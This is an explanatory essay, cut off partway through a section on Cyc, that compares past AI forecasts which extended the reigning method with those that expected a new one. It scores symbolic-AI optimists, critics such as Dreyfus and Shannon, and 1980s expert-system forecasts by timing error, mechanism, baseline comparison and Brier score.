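# How AI forecasts that extended the current paradigm fared against those that expected a new one

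## What the competing styles of forecast claim and how they can be scored

An AI forecast is a statement about what machines will be able to do, and often about when. People have published such forecasts since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, drew on a collection of 257, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Gaps of fifty years between these dates were common, even among experts. Some of the disagreement arises because every forecaster chooses, sometimes without noticing, whether to extend what already exists or to expect something different.

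Anyone who thinks about future AI systems has to choose between extending the current paradigm and expecting a new one. Past forecasts are an obvious place to look for help, but they are easy to misuse. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that people who believe in long-range forecasting usually list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while people who doubt it list a few that failed badly. A fairer test compares rival forecasts on the same question, using the same measures.

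At any given time, most AI research builds on one method, its paradigm. From the 1950s, programmers wrote rules by hand that told a computer how to manipulate symbols, for instance to prove a theorem step by step. The expert systems of the 1980s also ran on hand-written rules, but these held the knowledge of specialists, such as doctors, in one narrow field. Deep learning replaced the rules with training. A neural network consists of many layers of simple numerical units, and it adjusts the connections between them as it processes data. Deep learning became dominant after 2012, when a University of Toronto team trained a network called AlexNet on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and it recognised images far better than any earlier system. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that few researchers had expected so much data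 to help. Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to be useful. They belong to deep learning, though many people now treat them as a separate paradigm. Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on where one draws the boundary. Someone who predicted in 2015 that deep learning would one day write fluent prose was right about the paradigm in the broad sense, although other networks have replaced the particular ones used in 2015.

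### Four styles of forecast

In a hypothetical example, four people in 2000 try to forecast when a program will first transcribe telephone calls with no more errors than a professional typist. This is a milestone, meaning a stated capability whose arrival can be dated.

A trend extrapolation is a forecast that a measured quantity will continue along its past curve, whatever method drives it. For example, an engineer might say, "The programs' error rate has halved every five years since 1985, and at that pace it will reach a typist's level in 2010."

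A paradigm extrapolation is a forecast that the dominant method, improved or enlarged, will reach the milestone. The head of a speech laboratory makes one by predicting, "Statistical models of speech will match typists by 2010, once we train them on a hundred times more recordings." The laboratory head gives the same date as the engineer but also predicts which method will succeed.

A linguist disagrees with the laboratory head and makes a new-paradigm argument, a forecast that the dominant method cannot reach the milestone and that reaching it will take a different kind of method. The linguist says, "Statistical models will never match a typist, who follows what the callers mean. We need programs that understand conversation."

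Finally, an investor makes a jump argument, a forecast that capability will rise far faster than its past trend. The investor predicts that next year a single program will cut the error rate to the typist's level, nine years earlier than the trend implies.

Writers on AI commonly call both the linguist's and the investor's reasoning a "discontinuity argument". The shared name causes confusion because the linguist is talking about the method and the investor about the speed, and a person can hold either view without the other. People who reject jumps can also be talking about either method or speed. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years rather than months. His claim is about speed and doesn't specify the method.

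Armstrong and Sotala draw a related distinction between progress by "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, and progress by insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, tend to come out not absurdly far from the announced date. Insight is harder to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then more than 150 years old and still unsolved. Forecasters who extrapolate a method assume that the remaining progress is grind, and Armstrong and Sotala object that many never show that it is. Forecasters who expect a new paradigm say that an idea is missing, but they often give no date because it is hard to predict when someone will find it.

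### When the curve and the method part ways

The clearest case of a trend outlasting its methods comes from computing hardware. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Five technologies had produced the growth in turn: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each method gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. He therefore forecast that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019 but that computing power would keep growing, so his extrapolation of the trend included the end of its dominant method.

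Kurzweil's theory has held up in part. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly once new types of chip and cloud computing were taken into account, but that the fall has slowed since the mid-2010s, whereas Kurzweil expected growth to speed up. The earlier curve was also less smooth than the theory suggests. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus) measured performance over a century and a half and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, roughly when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. A change of method can evidently keep the curve rising but alter its slope, which makes it harder to predict dates from the curve.

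The reverse also happens, when a new method arrives and the curve hardly jumps. The size of a jump is usually measured in years of past progress. In an example from *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress, a quantity that has been growing by two units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a long standstill followed by sudden catching up does not count.

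The group applied this unit to AlexNet. In the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 every team mislabelled at least a quarter of the images, and in 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, that was worth three years of earlier progress if one takes the error rate itself, four if one takes its logarithm, and six if one takes its inverse. The figures are soft, since the contest was only two years old and two years do not make much of a trend. But all of them fall short of ten. Judged on this contest, someone who in 2011 had forecast a change of method would have been right, and someone who had forecast a substantial jump would have been wrong. The twofold difference between three and six years also shows how much depends on the choice of scale, so a jump forecast needs to name its measure in advance. (AI Impacts considers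 the base rate of large jumps across all technologies "extremely low", as it puts it in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*.)

### Four measures

The same four measures can serve for a forecast from 1957 and for one from 2025.

Timing error is the year a milestone arrived minus the year forecast, so it is positive when the forecast was too early. Suppose programs reach the typist's level in 2015. In 2000, the engineer and the laboratory head both forecast 2010, so each has a timing error of 2015 − 2010 = 5 years. Their horizon, the time between making the forecast and the forecast date, was 10 years, so the error is 50% of the horizon. The share matters because a five-year error is less serious in a forecast made fifty years ahead than in one made five years ahead.

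Both numbers have a precedent. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 old forecasts about population, technology, the economy and other matters, and counted a forecast as a success if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, in either direction. By that rule the forecast for 2010 fails, because programs did not reach the typist's level between 2007 and 2013. When a forecaster gives a range of years, Mullins uses the midpoint, as do Armstrong and Sotala. If a milestone has not arrived yet, only the forecast's minimum error can be calculated. For example, if programs still fell short of the typist at the end of 2026, the forecast for 2010 would be off by more than sixteen years.

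Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert panels 16%, but this is weaker evidence for extrapolation than the gap suggests. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. The trend forecasts came from three documents whose success rates ranged from 20%, for one on agriculture, to 68%, for one on space, so the subject may have mattered as much as the method.

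The second measure is whether the stated mechanism was right, since a date can be right for the wrong reason. Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of accuracy do not always go together. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In the invented case, suppose a neural network reached the typist's level after a steady but slower fall in the error rate. The laboratory head was wrong about the method. The linguist was right that the old kind of statistical model would not reach that level, but whether the linguist was also right about the need for understanding depends on what one thinks the network does. The engineer named no method, and so can be wrong only about the curve.

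Even a forecast that only extends a curve rests on assumptions. Armstrong and Sotala suggest finding them by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law did well on this test, since it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of catastrophe. A model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicted the date of the next technological revolution from the spacing of earlier ones, did poorly because it conflicted with many plausible views about why those revolutions happened when they did.

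The third question is whether the forecast beat a rival or a simple baseline on the same question. Without this comparison, a forecaster can collect successes by predicting only what everyone expects. The baseline may be a continuation of the past trend or the guess of an ordinary educated person. For human-level AI, the ordinary person's guess has proved hard to beat. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of expert forecasts placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of non-expert forecasts. When two people answer the same question in the same year, the error in years is a better guide than the error as a share of the forecast horizon. A rival who in 2000 had named 2020 for the transcription program would also have been five years off, but because those five years are only 25% of the longer horizon, the rival would seem to have done twice as well merely by naming a later date.

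The last measure is whether the forecast was precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy gives old examples of both precise and vague forecasts. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which is easy to check. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would qualify. Mullins rated each forecast on a five-point scale for how much interpretation it needed, and 41% of those checked needed a moderate amount or a lot. Forecasters can do better by planning for their predictions to be scored. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) began a yearly review in *Predictions Scorecard* of his 2018 predictions, which have dates up to 2050, and left the original text unedited.

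Some of the four styles produce vaguer forecasts than others. Extrapolating a curve tends to produce a year, which can be checked, while a philosophical case against the dominant method may produce nothing that an observer could check. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting the most reasonable testable claim from such a case. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. They reduce this to the claim that self-reference will cause problems that programmers will have to deal with. The reduced claim is more likely to be true but much weaker than Lucas's, so a scorer who makes such reductions for only one side biases the comparison. The sample is also biased, since striking forecasts survive in print better than dull ones.

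### Scoring probabilities

Some forecasters give a probability instead of a date: "70% that a program matches a typist by 2010." The standard measure for these is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For events that either happen or do not, the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains it as the mean of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

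Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is each probability and o is each outcome. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives three milestones probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and only the first two happen, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, and the score is their mean, 0.07. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who declares all three certain is right about two of them but scores 0.33, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

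Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that squaring the differences gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A person who believes that a milestone has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for saying 70%, and 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 for saying 100%. Without the squaring, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so exaggerating would score better.

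In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored weather forecasts by adding the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles the scale compared with counting only one. Ten actual forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell them apart could at best have said 30% each time, for a score of 0.42. The real forecasts therefore removed about 55% of the baseline's error. NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, calls this kind of proportion a skill score. It warns against comparing raw Brier scores across different samples, because part of the score depends on how variable the events were. A forecaster of easy milestones would therefore look better than a forecaster of hard ones.

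A single event is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked, put it at about 10%. He achieved one in 1942. *Failures in technology forecasting* observes that his forecast may not have been a failure, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and that only a larger and unbiased set of Fermi's predictions could settle the question. One event can still favour one forecaster over another. If a rival had said 50%, the outcome would favour the rival by five to one. This is modest evidence, since a reader who had initially trusted Fermi's judgment ten times as much would still prefer it by two to one.

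More events quickly strengthen the evidence. If a well-calibrated forecaster rates twenty independent events at 10% each, five or more will happen only about 4% of the time. But AI milestones are rarely independent. One new method can bring several at once, so twenty forecasts that all depend on the same method may provide little more evidence than one. Open Philanthropy also found that most long-range forecasters gave no probabilities, which leaves only their dates and reasons to judge.

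## Early symbolic AI and its critics, 1957–1973

The founders of AI expected hand-written symbolic programs to reach human abilities within a few decades, and some milestones within ten years. Their critics expected these programs to stall, and some thought further progress would require a different kind of machine. Both sides discussed the same tasks, such as proving theorems and translating languages, and nearly all the forecast dates have passed.

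### How the programs worked

A symbolic program stores a problem as explicit symbols, such as "P or Q", along with rules for rewriting them, such as replacing "P or P" with "P". To prove a theorem, it searches for a series of rewrites that leads from the starting expressions to the theorem. Trying every series soon becomes impractical, because ten possible rewrites at each step give a million candidates for a six-step proof. Programmers therefore added heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps but can miss the proof. A heuristic that keeps only two rewrites at each step leaves 64 candidates.

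The first well-known program of this kind was the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. Gigerenzer and Goldstein write in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that the program compared the current state of a problem with the goal and chose steps that reduced the difference. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, applied a more refined version of the method to puzzles such as ferrying missionaries and cannibals safely across a river.

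In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a lecture Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957, Simon and Newell (1958) made the case for expecting much more from computers. Computers had so far handled well-structured problems, which a known calculation can solve. Most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured, because the goal is vague or no workable calculation exists, and heuristic programs seemed to offer a way to handle these. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) list programs that already worked. One had learned to tell a written O from an A, another designed small electric motors, another played decent checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. But Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few".

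Human-level AI looked close because the programs seemed to work the way people do. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) thought a program could serve as a theory that predicts a problem solver's performance and explains the processes behind it. If thinking consisted of heuristic search, then success in logic was an early example of a general ability. They took the remaining work to be finding heuristics for other subjects, which is grind in Armstrong and Sotala's terms.

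### What the optimists forecast

Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of qualitative statements about programs. These are paradigm extrapolations because Simon and Newell cited the speed of research but did not plot a curve.

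Simon's best-known forecast, made in 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, found that people usually quote it without its context. Simon was discussing comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best. He expected people to keep their advantage in handling rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. The context does rule out a forecast of mass idleness. But people could keep a comparative advantage even over machines that could do everything, just as a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still does better to hire one. So unless Simon worded the forecast loosely, the context does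 not weaken its technical claim.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, was more careful in 1961, when he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". In a 1970 *Life* article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him making a much more extreme forecast, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quotation shouldn't count for or against anyone, because Minsky denied saying it and the article is unreliable on other matters. It calls the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot as fit to roam the moon for months, although the real one could barely get down a straight corridor.

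The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that once a machine was good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow and machines would take over all the problems of science. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then probably be possible at many times the expense, and getting from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. By 1970 he had pushed the date sixteen years later, to about 1994, give or take ten years. In the passages Muehlhauser quotes, Good does not tie the forecast to symbolic programs.

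These men were not typical of the field, at least by the end of the period. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and he published the results the next year. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. The survey came after several disappointments, so we can't infer from it what the same people would have answered in 1960.

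### Dreyfus's case against symbolic programs

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where his brother worked, hired him as a consultant to evaluate its AI work. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began with the record of four fields: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Dreyfus saw early success on simple tasks followed by unexpected difficulty in nearly all of them. Five US agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and had mainly learned how complicated language is. A researcher whose program proved theorems in geometry had written in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems about numbers within three years, but this did not happen.

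Dreyfus argued that symbolic AI's repeated disappointments had a deeper cause than a lack of time, because people avoid the difficulties that programs run into. He named three human abilities that he thought symbolic programs lacked.

Dreyfus called the first "fringe consciousness", the way things we don't examine one by one still guide our attention. A chess player asked to think aloud began by noticing that a rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Nothing in the player's account suggested a search of the whole board. Newell and Simon assumed that such players search unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if the unconscious search was so good, the player then switched to a slow conscious one.

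The second ability was telling the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program that first solved a simplified version of a logic problem and then filled in the details. Simplifying the problem requires knowing which rules make important changes. Dreyfus objected that the programmers had done this insightful part themselves by sorting the twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran.

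The third ability, ambiguity tolerance, is the ability to settle a meaning only as far as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another to a scientist at a bomb test. Dreyfus borrowed another example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box, a reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Grammar and a dictionary don't supply this fact, and Bar-Hillel thought the number of such facts was in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that recognising a face or an unfamiliar Cézanne takes all three abilities together.

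Dreyfus gave three reasons for thinking that programmers could not write down whatever was missing. First, a program that checks every fact that might matter never finishes, and one that leaves some out will sometimes miss a fact that does matter. Someone betting on a horse, for example, may need to know that it is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner. Second, a further program for selecting the relevant facts would need its own way of telling what is relevant, and so on without end. Third, the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are equally unsettled, so a program that must fix every meaning exactly would reason in a circle.

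From this he predicted that symbolic programs would do well at rote association and simple formal problems, such as tic-tac-toe or elementary logic. They would make only a little progress on complex formal problems, such as chess and the harder parts of mathematics, and none on everyday language or the recognition of varied patterns. Progress there "must await computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only existing model. This new-paradigm argument gave no date. For the near future, he recommended that people and computers share the work, with computers doing the calculating.

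Dreyfus made mistakes that affect how his forecast should be scored. He wrote that the limit of what programs could do "may be near", but it was much further off, even for symbolic programs. He also treated the limits of one method as limits of digital computers. His arguments concern explicit rules and step-by-step search, but he called for "non-digital automata", and digital computers later did the tasks in question. He had conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, then set the idea aside because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. He did not consider a program that borrowed the brain's general organisation without copying its chemistry.

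Dreyfus also overlooked a good clue about pattern recognition. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser had written that no program could yet generate its own features for telling patterns apart, and that until one did, the programmer's ingenuity would limit programs. Dreyfus thought even this too optimistic, because people do not recognise things from lists of features. Most of the later progress came from neural networks that learned their own features.

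### Networks as the rival method

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had reached a similar view four years earlier, with fewer arguments and more caution. At a 1961 panel quoted by Muehlhauser, he compared computers with the brain. One wrong connection usually makes a computer fail, whereas the brain's wiring looks locally random and the brain still works after losing many parts. Computers do one small operation at a time, while much of the brain is active at once. Shannon suggested that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer", in which groups of components work together and no single component has a simple function. He warned that such a machine might be very hard to invent.

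In 1963 he was more specific about timing. He thought research on simulated nerve networks was important in the long run but expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain. The simulated networks of the time had a few thousand cells at most, compared with the ten billion he attributed to the brain. Over the same period he expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming, then the dominant method.

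John Pierce of Bell Labs, another speaker on the 1961 panel, identified the weakness of the optimists' forecasts. When Minsky said he would bet that an existing computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

*Perceptrons* (1969), by Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, also at MIT, was another argument about limits, but it targeted networks, the rival of symbolic programming. The perceptrons they studied have detectors that each take input from part of a picture, and a single layer of adjustable weights that combines the detectors' outputs into a yes or a no. They proved that such a device can't answer some simple questions unless its detectors are impractically large. For instance, to tell whether the number of dark points is odd, at least one detector has to cover every point in the picture.

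The smallest case has two points, x₁ and x₂, each 1 if dark and 0 if light, with one detector for each. The perceptron outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. It should output yes when exactly one point is dark, which requires w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It should output no when neither is dark, which requires t ≥ 0, and when both are, which requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. But the first two conditions imply w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t ≥ t because t ≥ 0, so no choice of weights works.

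An intermediate layer removes the obstacle. One unit responds if at least one point is dark, a second responds if both are, and the output is yes when only the first unit responds. Minsky and Papert judged that extending the approach to networks with more layers would be sterile, but they offered this as an intuition, not a theorem, and called for research to confirm or reject it. The judgment was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams reported training networks with an intermediate layer on this problem, and networks with many layers eventually became the dominant method.

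The theorems remain true, but many people thought they applied more widely than they did. In a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report that *Perceptrons* soon reduced funding for neural networks to almost nothing. If so, the forecast helped delay the research that later proved it wrong.

### Replies and later verdicts

The first objections to Simon and Newell came from the mathematician Richard Bellman. His *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* opens by dryly advising would-be prophets, "Never make negative predictions." Bellman also thought it irresponsible to write of machines that think, learn and create without defining those words. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans", which made their claim bolder but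 no easier to check.

Papert (1968) gave the fullest reply to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He denied that the field had stagnated and complained that Dreyfus's evidence came almost entirely from old papers. Dreyfus had cited the slow arrival of machines that read print, but by 1968 several dozen kinds were on sale. A chess program at MIT had also beaten Dreyfus. Dreyfus's report contains at least one plain technical error, or very misleading phrase, in its claim that a checkers program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. With only five choices per move, there are 5²⁰ possibilities, about 95 trillion, and a computer checking a million a second would need three years for each turn.

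Papert had two stronger objections. The first was that people also overlook decisive facts at the racetrack, so a machine that sometimes does so may still be as intelligent as a person. The second was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny ones of the 1950s, without asking what a machine a thousand or a million times larger might do. Later machines were millions of times faster, which supports the second objection. But Papert expected the extra capacity to be used for more knowledge and logic, and he dismissed as romantics those who hoped for intelligence from randomly connected, self-organising machines. That description comes close to the neural networks that later made the best use of the capacity.

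Meanwhile, funders lost patience. In 1966 an official US committee found that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and had no immediate prospect, and the government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to end support for AI at all but two universities.

Half a century later, Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report expecting to side with its detractors, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He thinks "digital computer" in the report often means a computer programmed with symbolic techniques. Many passages hold up under that interpretation, though the call for non-digital machines does not. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh made the report one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). In an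 online version, *AI prediction case study 2*, they call its predictions "astoundingly prescient" but say that Dreyfus pushed them to extremes. They also think that a reader in 1965 had good reasons to doubt an outsider who contradicted the experts.

A commenter on that version compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock, since someone who answers "never" to every question about AI will be right for long stretches without knowing anything. That is a fair criticism of his general pessimism, but his report also forecast which tasks would take AI longest, which he couldn't have done by answering "never" to everything.

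### The scores

The theorem prediction is the easiest of Simon and Newell's predictions to match to a date. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, suggests that the closest match is the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved in 1996. That was 29 years after the 1967 deadline, an error of 290% of the ten-year horizon. This reading is lenient because a person had posed the problem and the program only proved the answer. On the same reading, Simon and Newell were right about the method they stated, because the program was an automated deduction system, and Dreyfus was too pessimistic about harder mathematics.

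The forecast that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs by 1967 also failed. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. Its computer had spent 56 of its 83 weekly hours on debugging and maintenance. The idea of the mind as a computer spread widely only after personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s, and even then most theories were not written as programs. The music prediction cannot be scored because the verdict depends on which critics one asks. In the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, although they were unsuccessful on timing at least.

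| Forecast | Style | Timing error | Was the mechanism right? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important theorem by 1967 | Paradigm extrapolation | 29 years, on a lenient reading | Yes, on the same reading | Moderate |
| Simon, 1960: any work by 1980 | Paradigm extrapolation | More than 46 years | No | Moderate |
| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion in 1978 | Jump argument | More than 48 years | Not yet tested | Good |
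| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Paradigm extrapolation | At least 25 years, if a generation is 30 | No | Poor |
| Dreyfus, 1965: language and varied patterns need a non-digital machine | New-paradigm argument | No date | Right about symbolic rules, wrong about digital computers | Moderate |
| Shannon, 1961: the same tasks may need functions spread over many components | New-paradigm argument | No date | Largely, though ordinary digital computers can run such networks | Poor |
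| Minsky and Papert, 1969: deeper networks are sterile | Limits argument against the rival method | No date | No | Poor |

Treated as probabilities, the answers to Michie's survey amount to a 27% chance of human-level AI by 1992 and a 59% chance by 2022. Human-level AI did not arrive by either date, so the Brier score is (0.27² + 0.59²)/2 = 0.21, slightly better than saying 50% both times. The figure is rough because nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

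The critics of symbolic AI did better than their rivals on every dated question, but so would anyone who had always answered "not yet". Dreyfus and Shannon beat that baseline by identifying the tasks on which hand-written rules would fail, and Shannon also described roughly what would replace them. Neither said when the replacement would come. Shannon came closest in 1963, when he correctly predicted that nerve networks would produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two.

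## Expert systems and hand-coded knowledge, 1980–1995

After the disappointments of the early 1970s, many AI researchers stopped trying to build general problem solvers and instead wrote programs that each did one narrow job. By the early 1980s some of these expert systems were saving companies money, and forecasters had to judge how much hand-written rules could do. Those who expected more useful narrow tools were partly right, but the rules did not produce the broad understanding that others expected.

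### How an expert system works

An expert system combines a list of if-then rules with an inference engine, a program that applies the rules to a case. Suppose a computer maker checks its customers' orders with three rules:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If the order has a controller but no cabinet with a free slot for it, add another cabinet.
3. If the order has two cabinets but no cable between them, add a cable.

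A customer orders a disk drive and one cabinet, which is already full of other parts. The engine compares the order with each rule's conditions. Only rule 1 fits, so the engine adds a controller. Now rule 2 fits, so the engine adds another cabinet, which makes rule 3 fit. The engine then adds a cable and stops because no more rules fit. Programmers call this forward chaining. No single rule mentions both disk drives and cables, but together the rules imply that this customer needs a cable.

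Leadership University's *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* describes how an expert system's list of rules grows. The builders get a rough version running quickly and try it on real cases. Whenever it gives a wrong answer, they ask the expert why and add a rule.

Each new rule can disrupt the existing ones. Suppose the company adds a fourth rule that removes any second cabinet if the customer's room is small. For a small room, the engine will add a cabinet under rule 2, remove it under rule 4, and repeat this forever unless a programmer decides which rule takes priority. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might clash, so three rules form three pairs and a thousand rules form 499,500. Most pairs never interact, but whoever writes the next rule has to know which of the earlier thousand it affects.

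Some builders gave their rules numerical weights so that stronger rules would override weaker ones. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat warned against this in *CYC* (1995). He wrote that people ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place just to make one rule slightly outrank another, which becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

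Expert systems also failed badly outside their subject. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), Lenat loved to tell people about a program that diagnosed his Chevy with measles. *Common Sense Reasoning* attributes this brittleness mainly to a lack of general knowledge, such as the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

### The commercial record

The best-known success was R1, also called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for Digital Equipment Corporation. It worked out which components each customer's computer needed, a job that Digital had failed to automate with conventional programs. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and puts the savings at $25 million a year. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes puts them at $40 million.

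Other companies followed. By 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development. The same textbook reports that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, roughly doubling every year. At that pace, it would have reached hundreds of billions by 1996.

But R1 was a poor guide to what a typical expert system was worth. DuPont's systems saved about $10 million a year in total. If that came from the 100 in use, they saved an average of $100,000 each, and R1 saved at least 250 times as much. R1 also needed costly rewriting to keep it working, according to Middlesex University, and *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* cites a 1987 paper on coping with "the problems of a very large rulebase".

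### Forecasts of intelligent computers

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The planners chose logic programming, in which a computer derives answers from stated facts and rules, and wanted new hardware that would make many deductions at once. They hoped the machines would converse in ordinary language, translate, and interpret pictures. The plan alarmed other countries. American companies set up a research consortium called MCC, and Britain restored the AI funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

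By the end of the ten years, the Japanese researchers had built fast parallel machines for logic programs, but the machines did not converse or translate as the planners had hoped. If ChatGPT, released in 2022, counts as the first system to converse well on almost any subject, the forecast was 31 years too early. It was also wrong about the method, since ChatGPT is a neural network and does not run on hand-written logic.

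Few people published forecasts of human-level AI in the early 1980s, though the Fifth Generation's goals make it look like a time of confident prediction. Muehlhauser knew of only three forecasts by individuals from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. He concludes that the excitement was mainly about commercially useful narrow programs. Even a 1984 *Fortune* article that called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering warned that few of them would routinely outperform human experts.

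### Cyc and the critical mass of knowledge

The most detailed forecasts about hand-written knowledge came from Cyc, a project that Lenat left Stanford to start at MCC in 1984. He wanted to give a computer the general knowledge that people fall back on when their specialist knowledge isn't enough. He thought a program needs such knowledge before it can learn much else, because learning happens "at the fringe of what one already knows".

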